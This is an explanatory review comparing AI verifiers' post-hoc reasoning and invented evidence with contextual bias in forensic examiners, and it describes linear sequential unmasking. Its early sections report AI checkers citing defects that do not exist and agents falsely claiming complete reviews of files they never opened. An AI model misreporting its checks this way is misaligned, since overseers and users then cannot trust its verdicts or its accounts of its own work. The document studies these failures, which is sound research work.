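# Conclusion-first reasoning and fabricated support in AI verification

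## What it means for a checker to decide first and find reasons afterwards

An AI checker, or verifier, is a language model asked to judge whether a proof, a program, a factual claim or another model's answer is correct. It returns a verdict, such as "refuted" or "proof invalid", and usually a rationale, meaning the reasons and evidence it states for that verdict. The rationale may not describe how the checker reached the verdict, though readers tend to assume it does. In conclusion-first reasoning, the checker settles on a verdict before it weighs the evidence, regardless of which comes first in the text. Separately, some of the stated evidence may not exist.

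### Where checkers work

A checker grades the output of other models. A large language model (LLM) that scores or compares answers is called an LLM judge, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) describes using one as the dominant way to evaluate model output. The reason is mostly cost, because human assessment does not scale to the volume of text that models now produce (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, *Faithful or Fabricated?*, 2026).

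They also review code. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, the company's AI reviewer accounts for more than one in five code reviews on its site, and more than 12,000 organisations run it automatically on every proposed change. They have since begun to check mathematical papers. Authors submitting to STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, could send their drafts to a Gemini-based tool that found calculation and logic errors, according to Google Research's *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*. ICML, a major machine-learning conference, ran a similar programme in 2026, and 92.1% of the 869 authors who answered its survey said they would use the tool again. That figure measures satisfaction, and an author can be satisfied with a report that wrongly flags some errors.

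Members of the public now use AI to check facts. *@Grok Is This True?* covers 1,671,841 English-language requests that users of the social network X made to two AI bots, Grok and Perplexity, between February and September 2025. When both bots rated the same post, one rated it true and the other false in 13.6% of cases. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies.

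The least visible use is in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever scores well. A simple program can score a sum with a known answer. For tasks without one, developers are turning to LLM judges, a shift that *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes in the recent literature. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) built such a judge for mathematical proofs. It reads a problem and a proof, summarises any issues, and then gives a score of 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound with minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The score serves as the reward for training a model that writes proofs, so the judge's errors affect what that model learns.

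### Why people read the reasons

A programmer who learns only that a file contains a security hole still has to find it, and Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, give this as the reason that practitioners ask for explanations. Their leading example is a short program with a "use-after-free" bug, meaning that it releases a piece of memory and later reads from it. An out-of-date comment suggests that the function cache_remove releases the memory, but the function only removes a key from an index. The model correctly reported a use-after-free, but placed it immediately after the call to cache_remove, where the memory is still valid. The program releases the memory a few lines later, just before it writes to a log. A developer who repaired the place the model named would leave the bug in the code.

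People also use the rationale to decide whether to believe the verdict, but it is a weaker guide than one might hope. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) asked 19 undergraduates to judge whether a model's answers to competition mathematics problems were right, some shown with the model's justification and some without. The students were right 83.6% of the time without the justification and 80.9% with it. Each student judged eight answers of each kind, so the gap is about four judgments in 152 and could easily be noise, but there is no sign of a benefit either. Language models doing the same task without room to reason went from 55.0% to 84.8% once they saw the justification. The justification seems to help readers who could not have done the check themselves, and I expect those readers to be the least able to notice an invented step.

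### Early verdicts and invented evidence

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its final answer. A rationale is faithful when it reflects what produced the verdict. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) use the word in this sense in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, where they ask whether a model's stated reasoning matches its underlying decision process. Post-hoc rationalisation means building a rationale for a verdict that is already settled, whether or not the rationale's statements are true. Fabricated support is stated evidence that does not exist in the material being checked or in the world, such as an invented flaw, quotation, source or test run. The term does not imply an intention to deceive.

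Post-hoc rationalisation and fabricated support can occur together, but neither requires the other. In an invented example, two checkers receive the claim that a bridge opened in 1932, along with a newspaper article containing the sentence "The first cars crossed in June 1934." Checker A also receives a note that the editor thinks the claim is wrong, and it settles on "refuted" because of the note alone. It then finds the sentence about June 1934 and quotes it exactly. Checker B receives no note and has no leaning. Partway through the article, it writes down a remark by the mayor about "our opening day in 1934", which appears nowhere in the text, and concludes from that remark that the claim is refuted.

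Both verdicts are right. Checker A's rationale is post-hoc, although everything in it is true. Checker B's rationale is faithful because the mayor's remark did produce the verdict, but the remark is fabricated. An editor who looks up the quotations will find B's fabrication but no problem with A. To discover that A's rationale is post-hoc, the editor would have to send A the same article with the opposite note and see the verdict change.

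### Invented faults and invented checks

When a checker invents support for its verdict, it usually justifies a rejection with a fault that the work does not have, and an approval with a check that it never carried out.

Invented faults are easy to find in hardware review. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 models 114 pairs of circuit designs written in Verilog, with one correct and one buggy design in each pair. Each model saw one design at a time. Together, the models rejected correct designs 325 times and accepted buggy ones 59 times. A model has to name a fault to reject a design, and the faults named in correct designs included misapplied Verilog rules and timing or reset requirements that were not in the specification. (One design that every model misjudged did not match its specification, so the models had some grounds for their verdict.) The models also correctly rejected buggy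 designs 1,309 times. In 94% of these cases the explanation named the real defect, but some of the remaining explanations named a defect that did not exist.

Training can leave room for this. Shao and colleagues at first rewarded their proof checker for using the right format and for a score close to the one that human experts had given. The score part of the reward was

R = 1 − |s′ − s|,

where s′ is the checker's score and s the experts'. Suppose the experts gave a proof 0. A checker that also gives 0 earns the full reward, whether the issues it lists are real or imaginary. The developers noticed the gap themselves and added a separate check on the issues.

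The clearest evidence of invented checks comes from Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They had AI agents, models that can open files and run commands, review five collections of files, including a set of mathematical proofs, a billing service's code and a release awaiting approval. A log recorded what each agent opened, and a file counted as read if the agent had seen a single distinctive line from it. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. Of those incomplete runs, 52.8% ended with an explicit claim of a complete review and another 27.5% did not mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects they might have reported, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file. The researchers made the file collections large and tangled because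 simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates apply to demanding reviews and should not be generalised to every task.

Invented faults and invented checks have to be detected in different ways. An invented fault usually refers to a specific place in the material, so a sufficiently skilled reader can look there and see whether the fault exists. Detecting an invented check requires a log of the checker's actions, because the false claim is about what the checker did, not about the proof or program. Invented faults usually accompany rejections and invented checks usually accompany approvals, but a checker may also reject a program by citing a failed test that it never ran.

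### Three claims that need different evidence

Nothing in these examples establishes that the verdict came first. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of finished work, an explanation they did not test and one that needs no early verdict at all. The research bears on three separate claims:

- (a) The checker settles its verdict before it reasons.
- (b) The checker invents the support it states.
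- (c) The early verdict causes the invention.

Evidence for claim (a) can come from inside or outside a model. Cox and colleagues trained probes, simple statistical readouts of a model's internal activity, to predict the final answer from the moment just before the chain of thought began. Researchers can also test a model from outside by deleting or replacing its reasoning, or by changing a biasing cue (information that should not affect the verdict, like the editor's note above), and seeing whether the answer changes. Predicting an answer early does not show that it was fixed, because a model may lean one way at the start and still be open to correction. In the same experiments, inserting misleading reasoning often changed answers that had stayed the same when the model's own reasoning was deleted.

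An early verdict can be right. A checker needs no deliberation to see that 2 + 2 = 5 is false. A checker that gives its verdict first also may not defend it. Mahmud's standard instructions were to give the verdict before the reason, and in 15 responses the model gave a verdict and then argued for the opposite one. In one of these, the model passed a circuit as correct, then explained that the circuit computed XOR instead of the specified XNOR.

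Claim (b) is the easiest to test because it requires no theory of what happens inside the model. Someone can look for the quoted sentence, try to reproduce the defect, or read the log. This is hard to do at scale without relying on another checker. Mahmud used two models as auditors and a third to settle disagreements. A human then confirmed 48 of the 50 explanations that the models had marked as citing a false defect. Because the human checked only marked explanations, this check would have missed any invented defect that the models mistook for a real one, and the true number of invented defects may be somewhat higher.

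Claim (c) is harder to establish, because finding early verdicts and invented evidence in the same model does not show that one leads to the other. A weak model might do both for lack of ability, or a flaw imagined early in the reading might produce the verdict. The test is to change the verdict, or when the model settles on it, while keeping the material the same, and then count the inventions. Cox and colleagues came close to this when they altered models' internal activity to push them towards a wrong answer. Some of the models' reasoning then included false premises that fitted the new answer, such as the statement that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The models were small, the questions had two possible answers, and the push continued while the models wrote their final answers, so the result supports claim (c) without isolating the effect of an early decision.

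The opposite experiment delays the verdict. Tapwal and colleagues had an LLM judge write notes with cited passages, locked the notes, and then had the judge score the candidates from them. Such a procedure would support claim (c) if it made judges invent evidence less often. Better verdicts alone would not support the claim, because writing before answering also gives a model more room to work out the problem. When Mahmud moved the reason ahead of the verdict, several models became more accurate, but the comparison did not measure whether their reasons became truer.

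Forensic examiners faced a similar problem long before language models existed. An examiner may have to compare a mark from a crime scene with a suspect's sample, and having already seen the sample or heard the detective's theory may influence how they interpret the mark. Forensic scientists responded with linear sequential unmasking, a procedure in which the examiner documents the mark before seeing the suspect's sample.

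## Experiments on contextual bias in forensic examiners

A fingerprint examiner who compares a crime-scene print with a known person's print can report an identification (the same finger made both prints), an exclusion (different fingers made them) or an inconclusive result. Crime-scene prints are often partial or smudged, so the decision takes judgment. Contextual bias is the effect of a biasing cue, such as news that the suspect has confessed, on that judgment. According to *Biased and Biasing* (Dror, 2025), fingerprint examiners see another such cue, details of the suspect's criminal history, more than 40% of the time.

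Most experiments on contextual bias record only the examiner's verdict. A changed verdict could mean that the examiner saw different features in the print or weighed the same features differently. Fewer studies also recorded the features examiners said they saw, and these bear more directly on whether people, like AI checkers, report evidence that is not there.

### Changed verdicts in fingerprint comparison

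Dror and Charlton (2006), in *Why Experts Make Errors*, tested six experienced examiners on prints from their own past cases, without telling them. Each examiner received eight pairs of prints, four they had previously judged to be identifications and four exclusions. Half of the pairs came with no background information, and the other half came with a detail that contradicted the earlier verdict. The detail might be that the suspect had confessed, if the earlier verdict was an exclusion, or that the suspect was in police custody at the time of the crime, if it was an identification.

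The examiners changed 4 of the 24 judgments that came with a misleading detail. Researchers still cite this result. For example, *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) says that examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments. However, the examiners also changed 2 of the 24 judgments that came with no detail at all, so the evidence for an effect of context is a difference of two judgments. If context had no effect and the six changes fell at random across the 48 trials, a difference at least that large would occur about two-thirds of the time. One examiner made three of the six changes.

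In all four changes under misleading context, the examiner gave up a past identification after reading something that pointed to innocence. Three became exclusions, and in the fourth case the examiner could no longer decide. None of the 12 past exclusions became an identification when the context pointed to guilt. The only exclusion that became an identification had no misleading detail attached. The experiment therefore offers no example of context leading an examiner to incriminate someone, although people usually have that error in mind when they cite it.

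An earlier experiment with fewer examiners produced a more dramatic result. Dror, Charlton and Peron (2006) gave five examiners one pair of prints each that the examiner had judged a match about five years before. A colleague presented the pair as the prints that the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid bombing investigation, and asked the examiner to ignore this and judge the prints alone. Four of the five no longer reported a match, with three reporting an exclusion and one finding too little information to decide. Two other specialists, who knew nothing of the context, had confirmed that all five pairs matched. Nobody judged the pairs a second time without the misleading story, so ordinary inconsistency may explain part of the result. It is unlikely to explain all of it, given how rarely the six examiners in the later experiment changed their minds when they had no misleading detail.

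Context seems to matter most when the prints are hard to read. In *When Emotions Get the Better of Us* (2005), Dror and colleagues had 27 students judge 96 pairs of prints. On ambiguous pairs, the students reported a match 47% of the time with no story. This rose to 66% after they had read about a violent crime, looked at disturbing photographs and seen the words "guilty" and "same" flash briefly on the screen. Their answers on clear pairs hardly moved. (Every student went through the conditions in the same order, so practice or tiredness could have contributed.)

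In *A Biased Opinion*, participants learned the result of a supposed DNA test before comparing fingerprints, and they too were more easily swayed when the comparison was harder. A misleading DNA result lowered accuracy where participants were otherwise doing well, and a correct result raised accuracy where they were doing poorly. Context can thus improve a verdict, but a court may treat the DNA result and the fingerprint verdict as two independent pieces of evidence when the examiner has partly repeated the DNA result.

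### A DNA mixture and a second opinion

Analysts often have to interpret a DNA sample that contains material from several people. Dror and Hampikian (2011), in *Subjectivity and bias in forensic DNA mixture interpretation*, studied one such mixture, from a gang rape case in Georgia. One of the attackers had testified against other men in return for a lighter sentence, and state law required corroboration before a court could admit his testimony. The original analysts reported that one of the accused men could not be excluded as a contributor. Dror and Hampikian gave the same data, without the background to the case, to 17 analysts at an accredited government laboratory. Twelve excluded the man, four found the evidence inconclusive and one agreed with the original analysts.

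The disagreement among the 17 examiners is the firmer finding, since they had the same data and followed the same guidelines, but it could have arisen without bias. Dror and Hampikian also describe an exercise in which a researcher at the US standards agency NIST sent identical mixture data to many laboratories. The laboratories returned statistics ranging from about 1 in 430,000 to 1 in more than a quadrillion.

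The comparison with the original analysts is much weaker evidence. It compares 17 opinions with a single conclusion from people who may have differed from the 17 in training or laboratory practice as well as in what they knew. Dror and Hampikian acknowledge that it is hard to draw scientific conclusions from real casework. Later summaries are less careful. Stewart and Kukucka write that analysts formed different opinions if they knew about the plea bargain, which sounds as if the researchers had told some analysts about it and not others.

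Many laboratories have a second examiner verify the first one's conclusion, much as one AI model may check another's answer. In *Testing for Potential Contextual Bias Effects During the Verification Stage*, Langenburg, Champod and Wertheim (2009) tested whether the first opinion influences the second. They gave 43 fingerprint specialists the same six comparisons. Sixteen also saw a worksheet and an official report with conclusions attributed to a world authority. Twelve saw conclusions attributed to a competent but ordinary examiner, and 15 saw no conclusions. The researchers also tested 86 medical students under the same three conditions.

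The earlier opinions affected both specialists and students, but students more strongly. Specialists became more reluctant to report an identification rather than simply agreeing with the opinion they saw, so their judgments were still not independent of it. The 28 specialists who had seen an opinion made only four errors in 168 judgments, while the students made 46 in at most 516. The specialists' low error count partly reflects their caution, because an examiner who declines to identify anyone cannot make a false identification.

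### The Mayfield case

None of these experiments recorded whether the examiners saw different features. There is a detailed account of that happening in the best-known real error. After the Madrid commuter train bombings in March 2004, the FBI matched a print from the investigation to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Other FBI examiners confirmed the match, and the FBI arrested Mayfield. An independent examiner, whom the court appointed at the defence's request, also confirmed the match. It proved false a few weeks later, after Spanish police had attributed the print to another man, and the authorities released Mayfield.

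*Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014) recounts how examiners wrongly matched a crime-scene print to Mayfield. The first examiner marked seven points in the crime-scene print. After looking at Mayfield's print, the examiner reinterpreted five of the seven so that they fitted it better. The US Justice Department's Inspector General, who investigated the error, concluded that the examiners began with as many as ten points of unusual similarity, then found further features "that were not really there", which Mayfield's prints had led them to see.

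The reasoning is circular because a feature that an examiner copies from the suspect's print will agree with that print no matter who touched the object. Each copied feature then looks like further support for the match, but that support is fabricated.

However, the early leaning towards Mayfield had a real basis, because the two prints were unusually alike before any features were invented. The investigation is also limited as a case report, because the investigators already knew that the match was wrong, and a single error cannot show how often examiners do the same thing in cases that nobody reopens.

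### Evidence that changed after the comparison

Ulery and colleagues measured how often fingerprint examiners revise their evidence, and their study is the closest human parallel to a checker that adjusts its evidence to fit a conclusion. They gave 170 practising examiners 22 pairs of prints each. The software first displayed only the crime-scene print. The examiner marked its minutiae, which are mostly points where a ridge ends or splits, and coloured each area to show how clear it was. The comparison print then appeared beside it, and the examiner could add, move or delete marks before giving a verdict. The researchers kept both versions of the markings. After they excluded prints that examiners considered unusable and responses with technical faults, 2,957 comparisons remained.

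Examiners left 87% of their original minutiae exactly in place. They deleted 7%, and they added new ones equal to 17% of the original number. The changes varied greatly with the verdict and with whether the two prints really came from the same finger, which the examiners did not know:

| True source | Verdict | Comparisons | Comparisons with minutiae added or deleted | New minutiae, as a share of those first marked |
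|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same finger | Identification | 1,695 | 90.3% | 21.1% |
| Same finger | Inconclusive | 554 | 55.8% | 14.4% |
| Same finger | Exclusion (wrong) | 130 | 40.8% | 8.5% |
| Different fingers | Exclusion | 427 | 28.1% | 4.6% |
| Different fingers | Inconclusive | 150 | 23.3% | 5.1% |
| Different fingers | Identification (wrong) | 1 | 100% | 76.5% |

Some of this is innocent, because a second print from the same finger shows the examiner where to look, and the examiner may then notice a real feature that was too faint to mark before. This would explain why examiners added more minutiae to same-finger pairs even when their verdict was inconclusive. Agreement between examiners also rose slightly after the comparison, which could be because they were finding real features or because they were all looking at the same comparison print.

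Among same-finger pairs, examiners also added more minutiae when they reported an identification than when they reported an inconclusive result. The extra minutiae may have persuaded them, or they may have decided first and then looked for more. The researchers recorded the marks before and after the comparison but not when examiners decided, so their data cannot show which came first.

A panel of examiners later reviewed a small sample of the changes and considered most of them reasonable. The panel was more worried that a few examiners had made large changes to compensate for a poor first analysis, and that occasionally an examiner had marked a feature in the crime-scene print that nobody could have detected without the comparison print. Examiners were supposed to colour an area as clear only if they were sure of every minutia in it, yet they changed minutiae in clear areas in 72% of the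 comparisons that ended in an identification. Changes were even more frequent in unclear areas. *Data on the interexaminer variation of minutia markup on latent fingerprints* reports that the minutiae examiners added or deleted tended to be ones on which other examiners disagreed.

These changes could affect whether an examiner had enough evidence to report an identification. *Measuring What Latent Fingerprint Examiners Consider Sufficient Information for Individualization Determinations* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014), a companion analysis of the same experiment, found that the tipping point was about seven matching minutiae. Examiners made 140 identifications with eight or fewer, all of them correct. In 93 of the 140, they had added at least one of the matching minutiae after seeing the comparison print, and in 85, fewer than six of the matching minutiae came from the original marking.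 An examiner's evidence can therefore depend heavily on the comparison print even when the verdict is correct, and a test that scored only verdicts would have missed this.

The one false identification in the study had the most extreme changes. The examiner first marked 17 minutiae. After seeing the comparison print, the examiner deleted 16 of them, moved the remaining one and added 13 new ones. According to the examiner, all 14 minutiae in the final version matched. Fourteen is a normal number for a correct identification, so a reviewer with only the final version would have had little reason to suspect an error. A reviewer who also had the original marking could have seen that the examiner had replaced nearly all of the evidence.

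Fingerprint examiners have sometimes openly reached a conclusion before finding all the points required to support it. The United Kingdom once required 16 matching points for an identification, so an examiner who was already convinced after ten had a reason to keep looking for six more. Ulery and colleagues cite an account by Evett and Williams of British examiners who reached an "inner conviction" and then used the suspect's print to "tease the points out" of the crime-scene print. This is conclusion-first reasoning, although every point they found may have been real.

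A comparison print can also affect the earlier decision about whether a crime-scene print is good enough to use. In *Cognitive and Contextual Influences in Determination of Latent Fingerprint Suitability*, Fraser-Mackenzie, Dror and Wertheim had examiners assess crime-scene prints either alone or next to a comparison print. Examiners were more inclined to call a print suitable when a non-matching print was beside it, even if the crime-scene print was highly unsuitable. The researchers did not test whether examiners invented individual features.

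### Perception and verdict in face recognition

Two experiments from 2025 tested contextual bias in face comparison. Stewart and Kukucka asked 149 American adults to act as facial examiners. In each of two tasks, participants compared a surveillance image of a criminal with three candidates whom face-recognition software had supposedly found. All the candidates were presumably innocent. In one task, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, they randomly described one candidate as someone who had committed similar crimes, one as someone who had been in prison at the time and one as someone who had served in the Coast Guard. They recorded both how similar participants thought two faces were and whom participants finally chose, so their experiment can show whether similarity judgments and choices change together.

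The confidence scores affected how similar participants rated the candidates. On a seven-point scale, they gave the candidate with the highest score an average similarity rating of 4.21, compared with 3.58 and 3.20 for the others. But the scores did not change whom they accused, as each candidate received about a third of the choices from the 110 people who picked someone.

The biographies had nearly the opposite effect. Of the 84 people who picked someone in that task, 51.2% chose the candidate with the criminal past, about twice the share of either alternative. The similarity ratings differed less. Participants rated the man with the criminal past as more similar than the Coast Guard veteran, but the overall difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). The ratings and choices should have moved together more closely if leaning towards a suspect always changed how the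 evidence looked. The comparison between tasks is imperfect because one used White faces and the other Black faces. Participants were also inattentive, and only 21 of 149 made fewer than two errors on a check of what they had read.

In *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions*, Curley, Breese and colleagues (2025) showed 195 people 36 short videos in the style of security footage, then asked whether a photograph showed the person in the video. They measured verdicts, confidence and speed. Before some of the photographs, participants read that a "super-recogniser", a person with exceptional memory for faces, had declared a match or a non-match. When the photograph did show the person in the video, reading that it was a match made participants more accurate, more confident and faster. Participants with better face memory were no less susceptible. However, only one participant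 scored at the level of a typical super-recogniser, so the experiment provides little evidence about how super-recognisers would respond.

### Objections and replies

Curley, Munro and Lages argued in 2020 that research on bias in forensic decisions needed to become more rigorous and more realistic. The most famous experiments have very small samples, and many of the larger ones use students or members of the public. There are also null results. Schiffer and Champod found in 2007 that neither information about the case nor the presence of a comparison print changed the number of features that participants marked during the initial analysis. This finding is in some tension with the Mayfield case, although the FBI examiners changed their evidence after the initial analysis, during the comparison.

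The samples are small partly because realistic experiments are hard to arrange. To test examiners on their own old cases during normal work, researchers need the examiners' consent in advance, access to their files and a way to keep the test secret. Comparing each examiner with his or her own past verdict removes differences between people, but 24 judgments are still too few for a reliable error rate. Realistic experiments can also be done with less secrecy. In 2012, Dror and colleagues ran fingerprints through a police database search and shuffled the list of results before examiners saw it. Stewart and Kukucka report that examiners spent longer on whichever print was at the top and more often declared it a match, whether or not it was one.

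In a 2019 systematic review, which Curley and colleagues quote, Cooper and Meterko counted 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines and concluded that they demonstrate an influence of confirmation bias. The effect is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to fingerprints or to one research group. The count does not measure how large the effect is in an ordinary case, and studies that found an effect may have been easier to publish. Curley and Munro, two of the 2020 critics, have since found an effect in the larger experiment with security footage.

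Few false identifications from real cases are known, because in most investigations nobody can independently check whose finger made a print, and an error may go undiscovered. The Mayfield error was found because another country's police were working on the same print. Researchers can avoid this problem by using prints from known fingers, but their experiments then lack the pressures of a real investigation.

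Researchers also disagree about whether expertise protects people from bias. Dror argues that it does not, and that experience may even strengthen bias by giving experts firmer expectations. Stewart and Kukucka cite a comparison in which misleading information affected experienced crime-scene investigators and undergraduates equally, but Langenburg and colleagues found a weaker effect in fingerprint specialists than in medical students. The tasks may explain the difference. The investigators had to form an impression of a whole mock crime scene, while the fingerprint specialists compared six pairs of prints, which is the kind of work they do every day.

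## Linear sequential unmasking: the procedure and the tests of it

People find it hard to ignore information they already have. In a 2006 meta-analysis covering 8,474 people, Steblay and colleagues found that inadmissible evidence influenced jurors' verdicts even after an instruction to disregard it. Trying to suppress a bias can strengthen it, according to Dror. Forensic reformers have therefore tried to control what examiners see and when. Linear sequential unmasking (LSU) is the best-known procedure of this kind.

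### From DNA profiles to other evidence

Krane and colleagues proposed the original version, sequential unmasking, for DNA work in 2008. An analyst who knows the suspect's DNA profile may read an unclear mixture in a way that fits it. Krane and colleagues wanted the analyst to interpret and document the crime-scene sample before seeing the suspect's profile. The analyst could revise the first interpretation without limit, as long as every change went on record.

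Seven years later, Krane co-signed a letter that tightened the rule and extended it to other kinds of comparison. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, argued that documenting a change makes a possible bias easier to see but does not prevent it. They kept the original order and added limits on revision. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, allow the examiner to add features but not delete them, or base the limit on the examiner's initial confidence. They called the procedure linear because the reasoning should run from the evidence to the suspect and never back.

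The letter lists five sources of biasing information: the crime-scene evidence, the suspect's sample, information about the case, expectations from past cases, and the culture of the laboratory. LSU mainly deals with the suspect's sample. An examiner who has seen hundreds of matches will still expect another one, whatever order the material arrives in.

LSU also differs from blinding, and one of its developers complained in a commentary on Lockhart and Satya-Murti's *Diagnosing Crime and Diagnosing Disease* that critics had confused the two. Blinding keeps information from the examiner altogether. The examiner needs to see the suspect's fingerprint to make a comparison, so LSU only delays it.

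In 2021, Dror and Kukucka published an expanded version, LSU-E, for fields that may involve no visual comparison, such as pathology and digital forensics. They also wanted to reduce noise, meaning the ordinary inconsistency of experts who have no particular bias. Under LSU-E, the laboratory or the examiner decides in advance which information to use and in what order, according to three criteria:

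- Biasing power is how strongly the information might push the examiner towards a particular conclusion.
- Objectivity is how little the meaning of the information depends on the beliefs and knowledge of the person reading it.
- Relevance is how essential the information is to the task.

The examiner starts with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that for a pathologist this is the body, and the police account of the death can come later.

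### A fingerprint case from start to finish

Suppose police find a print on a bottle after a burglary and already have a suspect. The steps in this example come from the 2015 letter and from *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022).

A case manager, who will not do the comparison, reads the file first. It contains the print, a note that the surface was curved, an email in which a detective mentions that the suspect has confessed, and the suspect's criminal record. The manager gives the examiner the print and the note, which is relevant because a curved surface can distort the ridges, but withholds the email and the criminal record.

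The examiner studies the crime-scene print alone and marks 12 features, rating confidence in each with the colours Dror and colleagues suggest, which are green for certain, yellow for low certainty and red for questionable. Eight features are green, three are yellow and one is red. The examiner saves the record before seeing any other print. If most of the features had been yellow or red, the laboratory might have asked several examiners to mark the print independently and then agree on a reading, still without seeing the suspect's print.

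Next, a second analyst searches a police database for comparison prints, removes the similarity scores and shuffles the results, because examiners tend to favour whichever print is at the top of the list. The examiner then compares the candidate prints, which include the suspect's, with the crime-scene print.

The examiner had marked a split in yellow on the crime-scene print, but one candidate's print has a ridge ending there. After another look, the examiner decides that the crime-scene print probably shows an ending too. The examiner may correct the mark, but the log keeps the original and the reason for the change. A change to a green mark would need more scrutiny. The laboratory might have another examiner review it blind, or forbid such changes entirely.

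Once the examiner has reached a conclusion, the second analyst can reveal the similarity scores. If the scores change the examiner's mind, the examiner has to document and justify the change. Finally, a verifier repeats the comparison without knowing the examiner's conclusion.

Different limits on revisions prevent different errors. In the false identification that Ulery and colleagues recorded, the examiner replaced nearly all of the original minutiae. Either a ban on deletions or a low cap on changes would have stopped that. But a ban on deletions alone would not have stopped the FBI examiners in the Mayfield case from adding features that were not there. A ban on additions would also have a drawback, because many correct identifications in Ulery and colleagues' experiment relied on minutiae that the examiner noticed only after seeing the comparison print. The 2015 letter presents the limits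 as options and contains no test of which works best.

### Rating information on a worksheet

Quigley-McBride and colleagues designed a worksheet to help laboratories apply LSU-E. The user enters a piece of information and its source, rates it from 1 to 5 on each of the three criteria, explains the ratings and notes how to limit any harm. Lower ratings are better, so the suggested ratings use subjectivity and irrelevance in place of objectivity and relevance. For a fingerprint case they include the following:

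| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | Handling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime-scene print | 1 | 3 | 1 | Examine and document first |
| Suspect's print, shown on its own | 4 | 4 | 1 | Reveal once the first record is complete |
| Database rankings and scores | 4 | 4 | 3 | Reveal after an initial conclusion |
| Another examiner's conclusion | 4 | 3 | 5 | Withhold from the verifier |
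| Suspect's criminal history | 4 | 4 | 5 | Withhold |
| Suspect's confession | 5 | 3 | 5 | Withhold |

The ratings are the researchers' own judgments, informed by experiments on bias, and they vary with the case. A very poor crime-scene print might get a 5 for subjectivity, while a pristine one might get a 1 or 2.

Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that laboratories could set cut-offs and never show examiners anything that scores above them, but they do not propose any values. A cut-off for biasing power alone would not work, because if it were 3, for example, the examiner would never see the suspect's print.

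The completed worksheet can also serve in court as a record of what the examiner knew. In earlier research, mock jurors gave more weight to testimony from examiners who had followed similar procedures. Adopting LSU-E may therefore make a laboratory's testimony more persuasive, whether or not it reduces errors.

### Tests of the separate measures

The full procedure combines five measures: withholding irrelevant information, ordering the relevant information, recording the evidence before exposure to the suspect's sample, limiting revision, and a blind second examination. No published experiment appears to have compared the errors of working examiners randomly assigned to the full procedure or to ordinary practice. Quigley-McBride and colleagues list studies from 16 forensic fields, but most of these test whether some piece of information biases people. They establish that bias is a problem,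 but not how well LSU solves it. The evidence also differs among the five measures, so a good result for one is not a reason to trust the others.

Withholding the biasing cue has the best support, because almost any controlled experiment on bias also tests it by including participants who never see the cue.

Ordering the information did worse in *Bias is persistent* (Oberlader and Verschuere, 2025), which tested it in criminal risk assessment with 308 participants, most of whom had no experience of such work. They read about a fictitious man who had gone to prison for raping a colleague. They then applied a scoring tool that predicts reoffending from an offender's age and criminal history, and the researchers told them that the correct score meant a below-average risk. Finally, they decided whether to set their own assessment at, above or below that score.

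One group received only the facts that the tool required. Before using the tool, a second group also received details that made the man seem dangerous, such as his lack of empathy for the victim. The third group received the same details after using the tool but before making the final assessment.

In the group without the extra details, 48% of participants departed from the tool's score, compared with 76% of those who had the details from the start and 72% of those who received them later. Nearly all the departures were upward. The results were about 7.5 times as likely if delaying the details had no benefit as if it had one. When the researchers excluded the 76 people who used the tool incorrectly, that ratio fell to 2.75, which is only weak evidence against a benefit, so delaying the details may still help slightly.

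When participants explained their assessments, 56 of the 99 who had the details from the start cited them to justify a higher risk. But nearly half of the people who never saw the details also went above the score, giving general reasons, such as that sex offenders often reoffend. Perhaps half of the 56 would therefore have gone above the score anyway and given a different reason. The details they cited were in the file, but may not have produced the verdict.

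*Blind to the Truth* describes a similar experiment on the credibility of a victim's statement. The 467 participants scored the statement on four criteria and then judged its overall credibility. Some read contextual information before scoring, some afterwards and some not at all. The context did not affect the scores, even for people who read it first, but it strongly biased the overall judgment, and reading it after scoring did not reduce that bias. The bias here entered between the scores and the overall judgment, so sound scores offer little protection if the person making the judgment is free to depart from them.

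Kukucka and Quigley-McBride criticised the risk-assessment experiment for only delaying irrelevant information, when LSU-E calls for withholding it from the examiner. They also objected that real assessors do not learn the correct score. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) replied in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* that forensic psychologists have little guidance about which information to use, and that German law requires them to assess each case individually. They said they had revealed the correct score so that everyone would start from the same point.

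The two experiments are good evidence that delaying irrelevant information is a poor substitute for withholding it, which matters in jobs where the assessor has to read the whole file. They are much weaker evidence about fingerprint work, where the information that arrives late is the suspect's print and the main worry is that the examiner will reinterpret the features of the crime-scene print to fit it. The first experiment also hints that ordering may help with the scoring itself, since 77% of participants who received the details late used the tool correctly, compared with 68% of those who had them from the start, although a gap of that size could be chance. The researchers then told everyone the correct score, which would have kept any such benefit out of the final assessment.

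The evidence on whether it helps to record observations first comes mostly from experiments that had another purpose. In the experiment by Ulery and colleagues, recording first did not prevent the one false identification. Because every examiner recorded first, we cannot tell from this experiment whether more errors would have occurred otherwise.

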